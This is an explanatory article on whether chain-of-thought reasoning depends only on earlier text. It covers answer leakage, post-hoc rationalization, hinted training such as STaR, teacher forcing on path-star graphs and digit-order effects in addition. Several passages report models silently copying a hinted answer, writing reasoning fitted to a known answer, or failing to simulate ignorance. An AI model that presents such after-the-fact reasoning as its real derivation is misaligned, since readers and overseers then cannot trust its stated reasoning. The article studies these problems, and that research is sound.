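# Requiring chain-of-thought to depend only on earlier tokens: why it matters for faithful and checkable model reasoning

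## What it means for a reasoning step to depend only on earlier text

A language model is a program that continues text. Most models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, from left to right. They tend to do better on multi-step problems if they write out intermediate steps before answering. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) named this written reasoning a chain of thought, or chain for short, and the practice has since become standard.

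People value chains of thought because the steps help the model reach right answers and give readers something to inspect. Both benefits depend on how the model produced the steps. If it works out 17 × 24 by writing down partial products and adding them, the steps contribute to the answer and the text records how. If it already had the answer and wrote the steps to fit, the same text may have contributed nothing.

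The earlier-text requirement is therefore that each reasoning step must come from the question and the text before it, without using later text or answers. Whether a step depends on later information is a separate question from whether the answer depends on the step, though the two are easy to confuse.

### Writing from left to right

Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, describes generation as a loop. A tokeniser first splits the prompt into tokens. The model then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a selection rule picks one, and the program appends that token to the text. The scoring, selection and appending repeat on the longer text until generation stops. The question plus the text so far is called the prefix, and a model that generates each token from the prefix in this way is autoregressive. A reasoning token is shown to the reader and also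 becomes part of the prefix, so later computation can use it, although Boman points out that it may not.

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, put the same loop into mathematics. A generator f takes a string of any length and returns one token. Apply f to the question, append the result, apply f again. After T rounds there are T new tokens, of which the last counts as the answer and the others as thinking. Actual models usually sample, so f returns probabilities instead of a single token. Write x for the question and z for a chain with tokens z₁ to z_T. The probability of the chain is then a product:

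P(z | x) = P(z₁ | x) × P(z₂ | x, z₁) × … × P(z_T | x, z₁, …, z_{T−1})

The vertical bar means "given". Behind each bar stands the prefix and nothing else.

The product form alone guarantees little. Probability theory lets anyone factor any distribution over texts from left to right, including the distribution of a writer who has already seen the answer y:

P(z | x, y) = P(z₁ | x, y) × P(z₂ | x, y, z₁) × … × P(z_T | x, y, z₁, …, z_{T−1})

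Both writers produce their tokens in the same order, but one of them also conditions every token on y, which the requirement forbids.

Joshi and colleagues show that a learner trying to recover f from only questions and final answers needs, in the worst case, a number of examples that grows in proportion to the length of the chain. If the learner sees the whole chain, that number grows only with the logarithm of the length. But the theorem assumes that a single generator, from a class of limited richness, produced every token of the training chains from the prefix. Chains written by someone who saw the answer may not satisfy this. The question "17 × 24" determines its answer, so such a chain is still a function of the question, but that function may have to perform the entire multiplication before the first word, and a class of simple next-step generators may not contain it.

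During generation, an autoregressive model cannot read later tokens because they do not exist yet. During training, however, the complete text is available and the model predicts all of its tokens in parallel, so the code has to block every position from using information further to the right. In *The Mask Is Not the Model*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) call the required property prefix invariance. If two texts are identical up to and including some position, the model's internal values at that position must also be identical at every layer. Their test changes the last token of a random text, runs the model on both versions and checks for differences at earlier positions.

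Kim and colleagues planted 192 faults in eight public models, and their test traced each one to the exact layer. Inspecting the attention masks, which normally block access to later tokens, found none of them. The test also confirmed a real defect in the released code of two models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, which process text in chunks of 256 and 128 tokens respectively. Information leaked backwards across the chunk boundaries until the researchers swapped in the reference implementation. Such a leak inflates training scores and disappears when the model generates its own text. This kind of software bug takes little effort to test for, but harder cases arise in models whose code is correct.

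### A worked example and four kinds of failure

A writer who does not know the answer to 17 × 24 might calculate 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408. In this answer-blind chain, every number comes from the question or an earlier step.

If a writer is told that 17 × 24 is 418, perhaps because of a misprint in an answer key, and is asked to show the working, they might write "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 78, so 340 + 78 = 418". This reads as a derivation, but the writer got the 78 by subtracting 340 from 418 so that the sum would match the given answer.

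A reader can spot the false step only because the answer key was wrong. With a correct key, the writer works backwards in the same way, calculates 408 − 340 = 68, and writes "17 × 4 = 68", which is true. This answer-conditioned chain matches the answer-blind chain character for character, so a reader can't tell from the text which one they are reading.

Answer leakage occurs when a chain of thought contains information about the answer that a solver would not have at that point. It can happen in four main ways, three of which can affect an autoregressive model.

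Few questions come with full working, but many come with answers, so developers often ask a model to write the working from a question and its answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting mismatch. The model writing the reasoning R sees both the question Q and the answer A, so it samples from P(R | Q, A), while the model trained on that reasoning must later work from P(R | Q). *STaR*, an influential method by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), shows the model the answer to problems it has failed and removes the hint before training. A prompt in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) supplies the correct solution and tells the model to "methodically reverse-engineer the logical steps".

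*Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) proposes a training method based on the hypothesis that it is generally easier to recover the idea behind a known solution than to discover it. The paper concedes that ideas found in hindsight may not be suitable targets for a model that has to predict them in advance. A model trained on reasoning written in hindsight still reads strictly from left to right when it answers questions, but the reasoning it learned to imitate depended on later text.

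A hint in the prompt can give the model an answer before it starts reasoning. A model that uses the hint is still reading only earlier text, but it is using an answer that the chain was supposed to arrive at, which is why the requirement mentions answers as well as text. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues give the example of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm and a prompt that adds the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may copy the 32 into its last step, where it would otherwise have written 30, without mentioning the hint.

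The activations a model computes from the question, meaning the internal numbers it uses to produce each token, may already encode an answer before the first reasoning token appears. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) defines post-hoc reasoning as reasoning generated after the conclusion is established, and points out that sampling the reasoning first does not make it the cause of the answer. Sometimes the answer comes from memory. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested models on forecasting questions about events from before the end of their training data, instructing them to reason as if they did not know the outcome. Models specialised in reasoning behaved least like models that really did not know, and their chains of thought looked the cleanest.

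The hardest case to define is a step that comes from an early version of the conclusion rather than from the steps before it. The product formula still holds exactly, because activations are a function of the prefix. A solver can reasonably form a hunch and then test it, but the hunch becomes a problem when the steps can no longer overturn it.

Diffusion language models can fill in the tokens of a text in any order. A user can therefore fix the answer and have the model fill in the reasoning that comes before it on the page, as *Rethinking Reasoning with MDLMs* (2025) did.

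### Valid, faithful and checkable

Calling a chain bad can mean that it is invalid, unfaithful or uncheckable. A chain is valid if each step follows from the question and earlier steps; a step such as "17 × 4 = 78" makes it invalid. A chain is faithful if it reflects the computation that led the model to its answer. A chain is checkable if a reader or program can verify the answer from the question and the chain alone.

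The writer who got 68 by subtracting 340 from 408 but reported it as 17 × 4 produced a chain that is valid and checkable but not faithful. The statement "I remember that the product is 408" could be faithful, but it derives nothing and gives the reader nothing to check. A proof that skips two pages of algebra may be valid even if its reader cannot check it.

Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition of "faithful", which requires that the steps be procedurally sound, that the answer causally depend on them, and that they disclose everything relevant that led to the answer. By that standard, an accurate record of faulty reasoning is not faithful. The narrower definition has the advantage of letting us call such a record faithful but wrong, and call a correct argument unfaithful if it played no part in producing the answer.

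A simple check for their condition of causal dependence is to replace an assertion with its negation. If the answer stays the same, the assertion was irrelevant. This tests whether the answer depends on a step, not where the step came from. The following table, again using 17 × 24, shows that all four combinations can occur.

| | The answer used the step | The answer did not use the step |
|---|---|---|
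| **The step used only earlier text** | The model multiplies and writes "17 × 4 = 68". It then adds 68 to 340 and gives 408. | The model multiplies and writes "17 × 4 = 68". At the end it recalls 408 from training and would have given it whatever the step contained. |
| **The step used later information** | The prompt contains the hint 418. The model writes "17 × 4 = 78" to fit, then adds the written numbers. Change 78 to 68 and the answer becomes 408. | The prompt contains the hint 418. The model writes "17 × 4 = 78" to fit, then copies 418 from the hint. Change 78 to 68 and the answer is still 418. |

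To tell the columns apart, experimenters alter the chain and check whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* cuts the chain off after each sentence and asks the model for its answer at that point. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaces the whole chain with an ellipsis, or inserts a mistake that implies the opposite answer. Boman proposes comparing the model's direct answer with its answers after its own chain, a correct chain from an outside source, a slightly corrupted chain, and an irrelevant chain of equal length.

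None of these procedures distinguishes the rows. The model in the lower left cell would pass all of them, because its answer does depend on the 78, even though the 78 came from the hint. To tell the rows apart, one has to know what the writer had access to, or remove the hint and see whether the step changes.

### An early test: the chain after the answer

Wei and colleagues ran one of the first experiments on whether models use their reasoning steps, as a check on their own method. They prompted models with a few worked examples, each with a question, a chain and an answer. The examples might have helped only by getting the model to draw on relevant knowledge, and not through the steps themselves. So in one variant they put the chain after the answer, which meant the model had to answer before it wrote any reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for LaMDA, a Google model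 with 137 billion parameters.

| Task | No chain | Chain before answer | Chain after answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths word problems) | 6.5 | 14.3 | 6.1 |
| MAWPS (mostly easier word problems) | 43.2 | 57.9 | 43.6 |
| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 59.5 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| Joining the last letters of the words in a name | 5.8 | 77.5 | 0.0 |
| Tracking a coin through several flips | 49.0 | 99.6 | 50.2 |

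When the model wrote the chain after the answer, nearly all of the gain vanished. Another variant replaced the reasoning with a row of dots to test whether extra tokens alone were enough. It scored 6.4 on GSM8K, no better than the baseline. These results are good evidence that LaMDA used the written steps to reach its answers on these tasks.

These results also date from 2022. LaMDA solved one in seven GSM8K problems with a chain of thought and very few without one. A stronger model that can do the calculation internally has less need of its written steps, so the LaMDA result cannot establish that the stronger model uses them. The experiment also doesn't show where the steps came from.

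*Post-Reasoning* (2026) studied prompts that ask for the answer immediately and for something else afterwards, on three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. Asking for a justification gave better results than asking for a statement of confidence, which in turn beat asking for a summary. The request for a justification may have improved the answer because it is in the prompt, and so in the answer's prefix, but the justification itself could not have helped because it came after the answer.

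### Keeping correct chains is not the same as asking for them

A developer who has questions and answers but no chains of thought can get chains in two ways. One is to have a model write them without seeing the answers, then keep only those whose final answer is correct. The other is to show the model the answer and ask for a chain that leads to it. Both methods produce chains that end in the correct answer, but the chains come from different distributions.

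Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, work out the first route by treating the chain as a hidden variable between question and answer. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a chain once one knows that the answer came out right:

P(z | x, y) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z) / P(y | x)

The first term on the right, the prior, is the probability that the model writes this chain without seeing the answer. The second is the probability that the chain ends in the right answer, which is 1 or 0 when the answer is the chain's last line. The denominator is the model's overall success rate on the question. The left-hand side is the posterior. We can sample from it exactly by generating chains without showing the model the answer and discarding those that end in a wrong answer, a method called rejection sampling.

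Two correct chains therefore keep the relative odds they had before filtering, which removes chains but doesn't rewrite them. If the model writes one correct solution five times as often as another, the first also appears five times as often in the filtered set.

Even so, the answer leaves a mark on the filtered set as a whole. Bayes' rule also applies to a single token:

P(z_t | x, y, earlier tokens) = P(z_t | x, earlier tokens) × P(y | x, tokens up to and including z_t) / P(y | x, earlier tokens)

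Although the model wrote each step without using the answer, the filter used it to select chains. Tokens that raised the chance of success, including those the model chose by luck, are therefore more common in the filtered chains than in the model's original output.

Invented numbers can illustrate the size of these effects. Suppose a model that hasn't seen the answer writes three kinds of chain. Derivations make up 0.30 of its output and are always right. Guesses surrounded by loose text make up 0.69, and justify-first chains, which settle on an answer and then build steps towards it, make up 0.01. Both of these kinds are right one time in ten. Correct chains are then 0.30 + 0.069 + 0.001 = 0.37 of the output, and dividing each part by 0.37 gives the shares after filtering. In the last column, the prompt shows the answer, so the model tends to write justify-first chains, and every chain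 ends correctly because the model can copy the answer.

| Kind of chain | Share, answer-blind | Chance of being right | Share after the filter | Share if the prompt shows the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | 0.30 | 1 | 81% | 35% |
| Guess | 0.69 | 0.1 | 19% | 5% |
| Justify-first | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3% | 60% |

All the chains in the last column pass the correctness filter, so applying it changes nothing. The share of justify-first chains has risen from about one in 370 to three in five.

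The filter is not especially good at removing lucky guesses either. On yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time, the same starting shares would leave 46% derivations and 53% guesses. Wei and colleagues read 50 LaMDA chains with correct answers on GSM8K and found only one that got there through faulty reasoning, according to their appendix (the main text mentions two). They attributed this to free-form numbers being hard to get right by accident, and found lucky answers much more likely on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

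*Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness* (2026) compares the posterior to the way people explain an answer they already know, leaving out the false starts. This is an appealing description of the formula, but a model with the answer in its prompt does not necessarily sample from the posterior, because nothing in the prompt makes it keep to the probabilities it would use when writing without the answer.

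In principle, one can correct for the difference by giving each correct chain from the prompted model a weight equal to its answer-blind probability divided by its probability under the prompt. In the invented example, derivations get a weight of 0.30 / 0.35, or about 0.86, and justify-first chains get 0.001 / 0.60, or about 0.0017. These weights restore the filtered shares.

Phan and colleagues tried a trained version of this. A chain's weight is the product of one ratio per token, and most of these ratios are slightly below one, so long chains get tiny weights, and training sometimes drifted towards empty chains. Careful tuning could prevent that, but then the model that saw the answers learned to write like the answer-blind model until the very end and insert the correct answer, whether or not it fitted the preceding text. A correctness filter would have kept those chains. In one run,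 the divergence between the two models was about 0.61 nats up to the final-answer part and about 42.5 nats within it, where zero would mean identical behaviour.

Evidence from outside reasoning supports this. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) drew a billion responses from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to measure how closely various shortcuts reproduce the posterior for rare behaviours, such as swearing or slipping into Chinese. Prompting for the behaviour took little computation but stayed far from the true distribution, and using more computation to choose the prompt soon stopped helping. A simple text search can detect these surface features, so the gap may be a different size in mathematical reasoning.

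Rejection sampling has no such gap, but it takes a lot of compute. The expected number of attempts per correct chain is one divided by the model's success rate. If the model gets a question right once in a thousand tries, a developer must generate about a thousand answer-blind chains to keep one. A model with the answer in its prompt can produce a chain that passes the filter on the first attempt.

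## Solutions whose first step depends on the last: path finding and addition

Some solutions are hard to write from left to right even when nobody has leaked the answer. If the first token depends on everything that comes after it, the writer has to solve the whole problem before writing anything. A writer who does this still meets the requirement to depend only on earlier text, since the question alone determines the solution. But the written steps come too late to help with choosing the first token, which was the only difficult decision. Path finding and addition are two simple tasks with this property, and they expose a weakness in the usual way of training language models.

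### Teacher forcing

In training, a model predicts each token of a finished text from the true tokens before it, whatever the model itself would have written there. This procedure is known as teacher forcing. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the tokens of the correct response to a question x, training adjusts the model to increase

log P(r₁ | x) + log P(r₂ | x, r₁) + log P(r₃ | x, r₁, r₂) + …

At test time there is no correct text to supply, and the model continues from its own output.

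A common criticism of this arrangement is that mistakes accumulate at test time. With a 1% chance of error per token, a 200-token text has a more than 86% chance of containing a mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that this criticism assumes training has produced a good next-token predictor. They designed a task on which training fails to produce one.

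### The path-star graph

A path-star graph has a start node with several arms leading away from it, each a simple chain of nodes. The question lists the edges in random order and names the start node and a goal, which lies at the end of one arm. The model has to write the path from start to goal. Suppose the start is 12, the goal is 22 and the edges are

31→5, 12→40, 3→22, 7→31, 12→7, 40→3

The correct path is 12, 40, 3, 22. Under teacher forcing, the model is given 12 and 40 when it predicts the next node. The only edge leaving 40 leads to 3, and the only edge leaving 3 leads to 22, so the model can predict both nodes correctly without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer.

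The shortcut doesn't work for 40, because two edges leave 12. To choose between them, the model has to trace back from 22 to 3 and from 3 to 40, then check that 40 is next to 12, all before writing the first node after the start. Each lookup is easy, but once the model has learned the shortcut, the only remaining training signal is whether that first node was right. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this signal is too weak. If the solution combines l operations, each from a set of C candidates, there are C^l combinations to search, and a combination with one wrong operation scores no better than one with every operation wrong. With ten candidates and four operations, there would be 10,000 combinations.

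Teacher forcing therefore gives the model the hard part of the answer even though the model sees only earlier text, because that text contains a correct decision that the model did not make.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 examples each: a small transformer (the standard language-model architecture) trained from scratch, GPT-2 Large, which was already trained on ordinary text, and Mamba, which has a recurrent design. Node labels were drawn from 100 numbers, and the training and test graphs had the same shape. On new graphs, all three models did about as well as picking an arm at random, or worse. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-2 Large; path lengths include the start node.

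| Arms | Nodes in path | Random guess | Normal order | First node only | Reverse order | No supplied prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

Two checks show that the models fail at choosing the first node after the start. When given a random neighbour of the start node, GPT-2 Large followed that arm to its end more than 99% of the time on all but the twenty-arm graphs, whether or not the goal was there. When given the correct neighbour, the small transformer completed paths of up to 40 nodes with very few errors, so accumulated mistakes cannot explain the failure.

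Writing the path in reverse removes the difficulty. The model starts from the goal, which is in the question, and writes 22, 3, 40, 12. Only one edge leads into each node, so each step takes a single lookup in the earlier text.

The last column shows a remedy that keeps the path in its original order. "Teacherless" training replaces the correct path in the model's input with identical dummy tokens, so the model must predict the whole path from the graph. This blocks the shortcut but often makes the task too hard to learn. The small transformer solved only the smallest graphs this way, and Mamba solved none. Where GPT-2 Large succeeded on the graphs with five arms, it learned the nodes nearest the goal first and the one next to the start last, although its training did not specify that order.

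### How much the failure proves

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that the problem extends well beyond graphs. A novelist may have to decide how a conflict will be resolved before introducing it, and they conjectured that a model trained on novels would learn to explain plot twists from earlier chapters without learning to plan them. They did not test this, and acknowledged that they had not shown the failure in very large models.

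Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure and then changed how the question presents the graph. A left-to-right model solved the task in all 11 runs at every size from two to five arms when the question named the start and goal before the graph and kept the edges of each arm in order, but it never solved the task when the edges were shuffled. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from reconstructing the arms from shuffled edges. The ordered version is a weak test of planning, though, because a model can solve it by counting back a fixed number of positions from the goal.

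*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) raised a stronger objection by showing that left-to-right models can learn the task from shuffled edges. Ordinary teacher forcing was enough after small changes to the training data, such as hiding some of the earlier path nodes, mixing paths of different lengths, or naming a random node on the arm as the goal. Some of these changes leave the shortcut available, but all of them provide easier versions of the backward trace. If the goal in the example were 3 instead of 22, the model would need one fewer lookup and could build up to longer traces.

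Frydenlund also had models list the two ends of every arm in pairs before writing the path. After writing one end, a model only had to follow the arm to the other, with no choice to make. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. Frydenlund concludes that the difficulty is reconstructing the graph, not planning, and that the result provides little evidence about more complex tasks. But none of the successful changes kept working as the graphs grew.

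Differences in training data explain some of the conflicting reports. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) notes that several later papers generate new graphs for every batch, which is easier than learning from a fixed set of 200,000 graphs. When Frydenlund returned to the original settings, training with random goals succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs.

Next-token training can therefore teach a model to plan, at least in some cases, but the model seems to need more training the more it must work out before its first token. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) compares left-to-right models with diffusion models, which learned to fill in the path from the goal backwards. As the graphs grew, the left-to-right models needed far more training examples than the diffusion models. The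 gap disappeared when both kinds of model had to write the path in reverse or predict only the node after the start.

Changing what the model predicts can help too. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained models on graphs with two arms and five nodes per path. Models that predicted only the next token stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they had, while those that also predicted the token after it reached 100% with 500,000 examples. The method still satisfies the earlier-text requirement because the later token is a training target and never an input, and the model writes one token at a time as usual at test time.

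Huang and colleagues also tried trees that branch at every node, where a model can no longer just follow the only available edge. Next-token training improved with more data on these trees, but predicting several tokens was still better in most settings, so its advantage cannot come only from blocking that shortcut. For a simplified two-layer transformer, they proved that the additional target leads the model to find the goal first and trace backwards from it. Predicting several tokens is not reliable either. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) found that models trained this way failed on graphs with five arms and five nodes per path. Only the paper's own method, which trains a model to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear, reached perfect accuracy.

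### Adding from the right

Addition raises the same problem. A model that writes 367 + 458 = 825 in the usual order must begin with the 8. The hundreds digits add up to only 7, so the 8 depends on a carry from the tens. Here the tens carry whatever the units are, because 6 + 5 is already 11. In 347 + 458 = 805, however, the tens digits add up to 9 and carry only because the units do. If 347 were 341, the sum would be 799. The first digit of the answer can therefore depend on the last digits of both numbers.

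If the model writes the digits of 825 in reverse, it starts with 7 + 8 = 15 and writes 5. For the next digit, it adds 6, 5 and the carry from the units. It can tell there was a carry because the 5 it wrote is smaller than 7, one of the digits it added. It writes 2, then gets the 8 in the same way.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, tested this on numbers of up to three digits with a 10.6-million-parameter model trained from scratch. It reached 87.18% accuracy in the normal order and 99.97% in reverse. Reversed addition improved abruptly at about 2,500 examples, while normal addition levelled off at a little over 85% even with 10,000. Writing out the digit sums and carries as well cut the number of examples needed for perfect accuracy to 2,000, and more detailed working cut it to 1,000.

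Current models add three-digit numbers without difficulty, so these results are historical. Even the small model learned to anticipate carries in most cases, so the normal digit order made addition harder to learn but did not prevent it. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that teacherless training also helped with addition, though slightly less than reversing the digits did.

A format that makes a step available from earlier text does not guarantee that the model uses that step to reach its answer. A model that writes a sum from right to left, for example, may not calculate it column by column. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers and found that they learned the higher digits before the lower ones, whichever direction they wrote the answer in. Lee and colleagues replaced the written digit sums and carries in their training data with random ones but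 kept the final answers correct. The model needed more examples but eventually reached full accuracy. The random values contained no information about the sum, so the model must have found the answers without using them.

### Solutions that leave out the search

Textbooks and papers rarely present a hard solution in the order its author found it, and *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) argues that this matters for training. A worked solution in school algebra usually follows the process that produced it. For harder problems, the process includes much unwritten exploration, and an early step in the written solution may be there only because of something the author discovered much later. In that respect, a polished proof resembles an answer-conditioned chain, even if its author began without knowing the answer.

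The number game Countdown shows what a finished solution can leave out. Players combine the given numbers by arithmetic, using each number once, to reach a target. To make 10 from 2, 3 and 5, one can write 2 + 3 = 5 and then 5 + 5 = 10. This is correct, but it doesn't explain why one would start with 2 + 3. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives the full record of a search for the same target. The search begins with 2 × 5 = 10, leaving 3 and 10, which make 13 or 7. It goes back and tries 2 × 3 = 6, leaving 5 and 6, which make 11 or 1. It tries 2 + 3 only after these attempts fail. Each step follows from the question and the attempts written before it.

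The format comes from *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee et al., 2024), which trained two 250-million-parameter models on the same 500,000 Countdown problems, each with four starting numbers. One model learned from clean, optimal solutions. The other learned from records of 12 simple search strategies, including their dead ends, and only about 57% of these records reached the target. On new sets of numbers, the model trained on clean solutions solved 25.73% of problems and the model trained on search records solved 51.27%, despite having seen far fewer correct solutions.

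Part of this gain comes from the searching model's extra attempts. It could try many combinations, and Gandhi and colleagues counted a problem as solved if the correct path appeared anywhere in its output. The other model had learned to commit to a single path. The comparison shows that writing out the search helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from learning better first moves. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the searching models solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the original search strategies could solve.

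*On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) found that, in shortest-path problems, transformers trained on records of roundabout searches predicted their next tokens with more confidence than transformers trained on efficient ones. The path-star task, by contrast, does not allow exploration. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) uses it as a hard problem for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), with 25 arms and paths of length 20. The paper notes that a model that picks the wrong arm has no built-in way to go back.

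### Writing the plan before the step that needs it

Instead of reversing a text or writing out a whole search, a developer can copy a later part of the text to an earlier position. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) do this with training texts, placing the copied passage between two special markers. In the example with start 12 and goal 22, the training text might contain 12, then a marked 3, then 40, 3, 22. The inserted 3 is easy to find because it is one edge from the goal, and once 3 is written, 40 is easy to find because it is one edge from 3. They never insert the first node after the start, since that would reveal the choice the model has to learn to make.

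The researchers trained a Llama model with one billion parameters on 200,000 path-star examples, an equal mix of altered and unaltered texts. With ordinary training, the model's accuracy was no better than chance. Training with insertions gave 100% accuracy on five-node paths with 2, 5 and 20 arms, even when the model wrote its answer directly at test time, without a marked plan. On ten-node paths with two arms, accuracy stayed at around 50% when the model answered directly, but rose to 91% when it first wrote its own plan. The 91% came from a version of the method that varied which later nodes it inserted. A version that always inserted nodes from the same positions reached only 57% with the model's own plans, but 100% when the researchers supplied the correct nodes.

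The gap between 57% and 100% arises because supplying the correct nodes at test time leaks the answer. During training, the inserted nodes come from later in the text, because whoever prepares the data can see all of it. At test time, the model must produce those nodes itself to meet the requirement that it depend only on earlier text.

A larger pretrained model can work out more before its first token, but the difficulty remains. With ordinary training, a three-billion-parameter Llama model solved five-node paths perfectly with two and five arms, but it remained at chance with twenty arms or with ten-node paths.

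Thankaraj and colleagues also tried their method on children's stories, inserting a later sentence as a stated goal. GPT-4, used as the judge, chose stories written towards a specified sentence over stories from an ordinarily trained model prompted with examples 76.5% of the time. When neither model was given a goal, GPT-4 chose the new model's stories only 40.4% of the time. The insertions made stories easier to steer, but these results give no evidence that the model learned to plan better stories by itself.

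In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) keep the plan inside the model instead. Before producing certain tokens, their model feeds its internal state back into itself for several steps, and training compares the results with the tokens that follow. This improved performance on mazes and Sudoku, but these steps never appear as text, so a reader cannot check them.

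## Reasoning written with the answer in view: STaR and a controlled test in 2026

Thankaraj and colleagues took the nodes they inserted into their path-star texts from complete solutions. A developer who has only final answers can keep the model's own attempts that reach the right answer, but the model may never reach it on a hard question. The developer must then drop the question or show the model the answer.

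### How STaR uses a hint

Zelikman and colleagues built STaR around GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters that could solve only about 3% of GSM8K problems. One round of the method has five steps:

1. Show the model about ten worked examples and a training question, and have it write a chain and an answer. Repeat for every training question.
2. Keep the chains that end in the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, mark the correct answer in the prompt and have it try again. Keep the new chain if it ends in the marked answer.
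4. Remove the hints, so that each chain follows the bare question.
5. Train a fresh copy of the original model on all the chains kept so far in the round, and use that copy for the next round.

Zelikman and colleagues call the third step rationalization. They added it because a model trained only on questions it can already answer gets no training signal from the others and eventually stops improving. One of their prompts contains a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, with the option "grocery cart" marked as correct. The reasoning in the worked solution is that the answer should be a place that holds groceries before checkout.

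The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question.

| GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Trained on answers without chains | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR with hints nearly matched the 73.0% scored by a version of GPT-3 that was 30 times larger and trained on answers alone. In the final round, hinted chains covered only 8.5% of the training questions, but the model solved 78.2% of the training questions without a hint, compared with 69.7% when it had trained without hints. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from questions that the model first saw with a hint and later solved alone. On GSM8K, hinted chains covered just 0.5% of the questions and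 the run with hints had ten extra rounds, so its gain of 0.6 points is weak evidence that hints help. Hints helped more with adding long numbers, where they let GPT-J learn several lengths at once instead of one at a time.

The hinted chains were often poor. One question was where in an American town the courthouse is likely to be, with "center of town" marked as correct. GPT-J wrote that the capital city is the location of the capital of a state, and concluded that the answer was the center of town. Zelikman and colleagues thought many of these chains looked more like template-matching than reasoning, though no worse than the chains GPT-J wrote without hints before training.

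Some STaR experiments also left hints in the training data, and the model learned to rely on them. When asked where a man might be waiting for his wife to arrive from France, the model wrote that people wait for flights at airports, then chose the train station, which the dataset lists as correct. A filter that checks only the final answer accepts both this chain and the earlier one.

Zelikman and colleagues also tried replacing the hints with more random sampling, but got worse models because more chains reached the right answer through bad reasoning. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, chose random sampling over hints because, in their preliminary experiments with much larger models, hints led to substantially more solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning.

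### The case for conditioning on the answer

There is a respectable mathematical argument for STaR's hint. The answer is evidence about which chains are good, and a method that ignores it wastes information. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RAVR*, turn this into a theorem. Let s(z) be the probability that the model gives the correct answer after writing chain z, and let μ be the average of s(z) over the chains it writes from the question alone. By Bayes' rule, learning the answer multiplies the probability of each chain by s(z)/μ. The average of s(z) then becomes

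μ + Var(s)/μ

where Var(s) is the variance of s(z) over the original chains. A variance is never negative, so the average can't fall. Suppose half of a model's chains lead to the right answer 10% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. Then μ is 0.3 and the variance is 0.04, so conditioning on the answer raises the average to about 0.43.

The theorem applies only to the exact posterior. A chain that just states the correct answer also has a high s(z), and prompting the model for a justification can make such chains common.

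Lin and colleagues try to prevent this by training one model in two roles. In one role it is given the question and the answer, and in the other only the question. Their training objective rewards answer-conditioned chains that make the correct answer more likely than the model's question-only chains do. It also penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of chains, so an answer-conditioned chain is penalised more if the model would be unlikely to write it without the answer. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* instead uses two models, only one of which is given the answer. They start as copies of each other and train in turn.

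Lin and colleagues first tested 50 questions that Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, had failed to solve in eight attempts. For more than half of them, the model, when given the answer, wrote a chain of thought that GPT-5 judged coherent and free of signs that the model already knew the answer. After training, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, rose from 21.5% to 40.9%. Training with DAPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that uses the answer only for scoring, brought the score to 35.4%.

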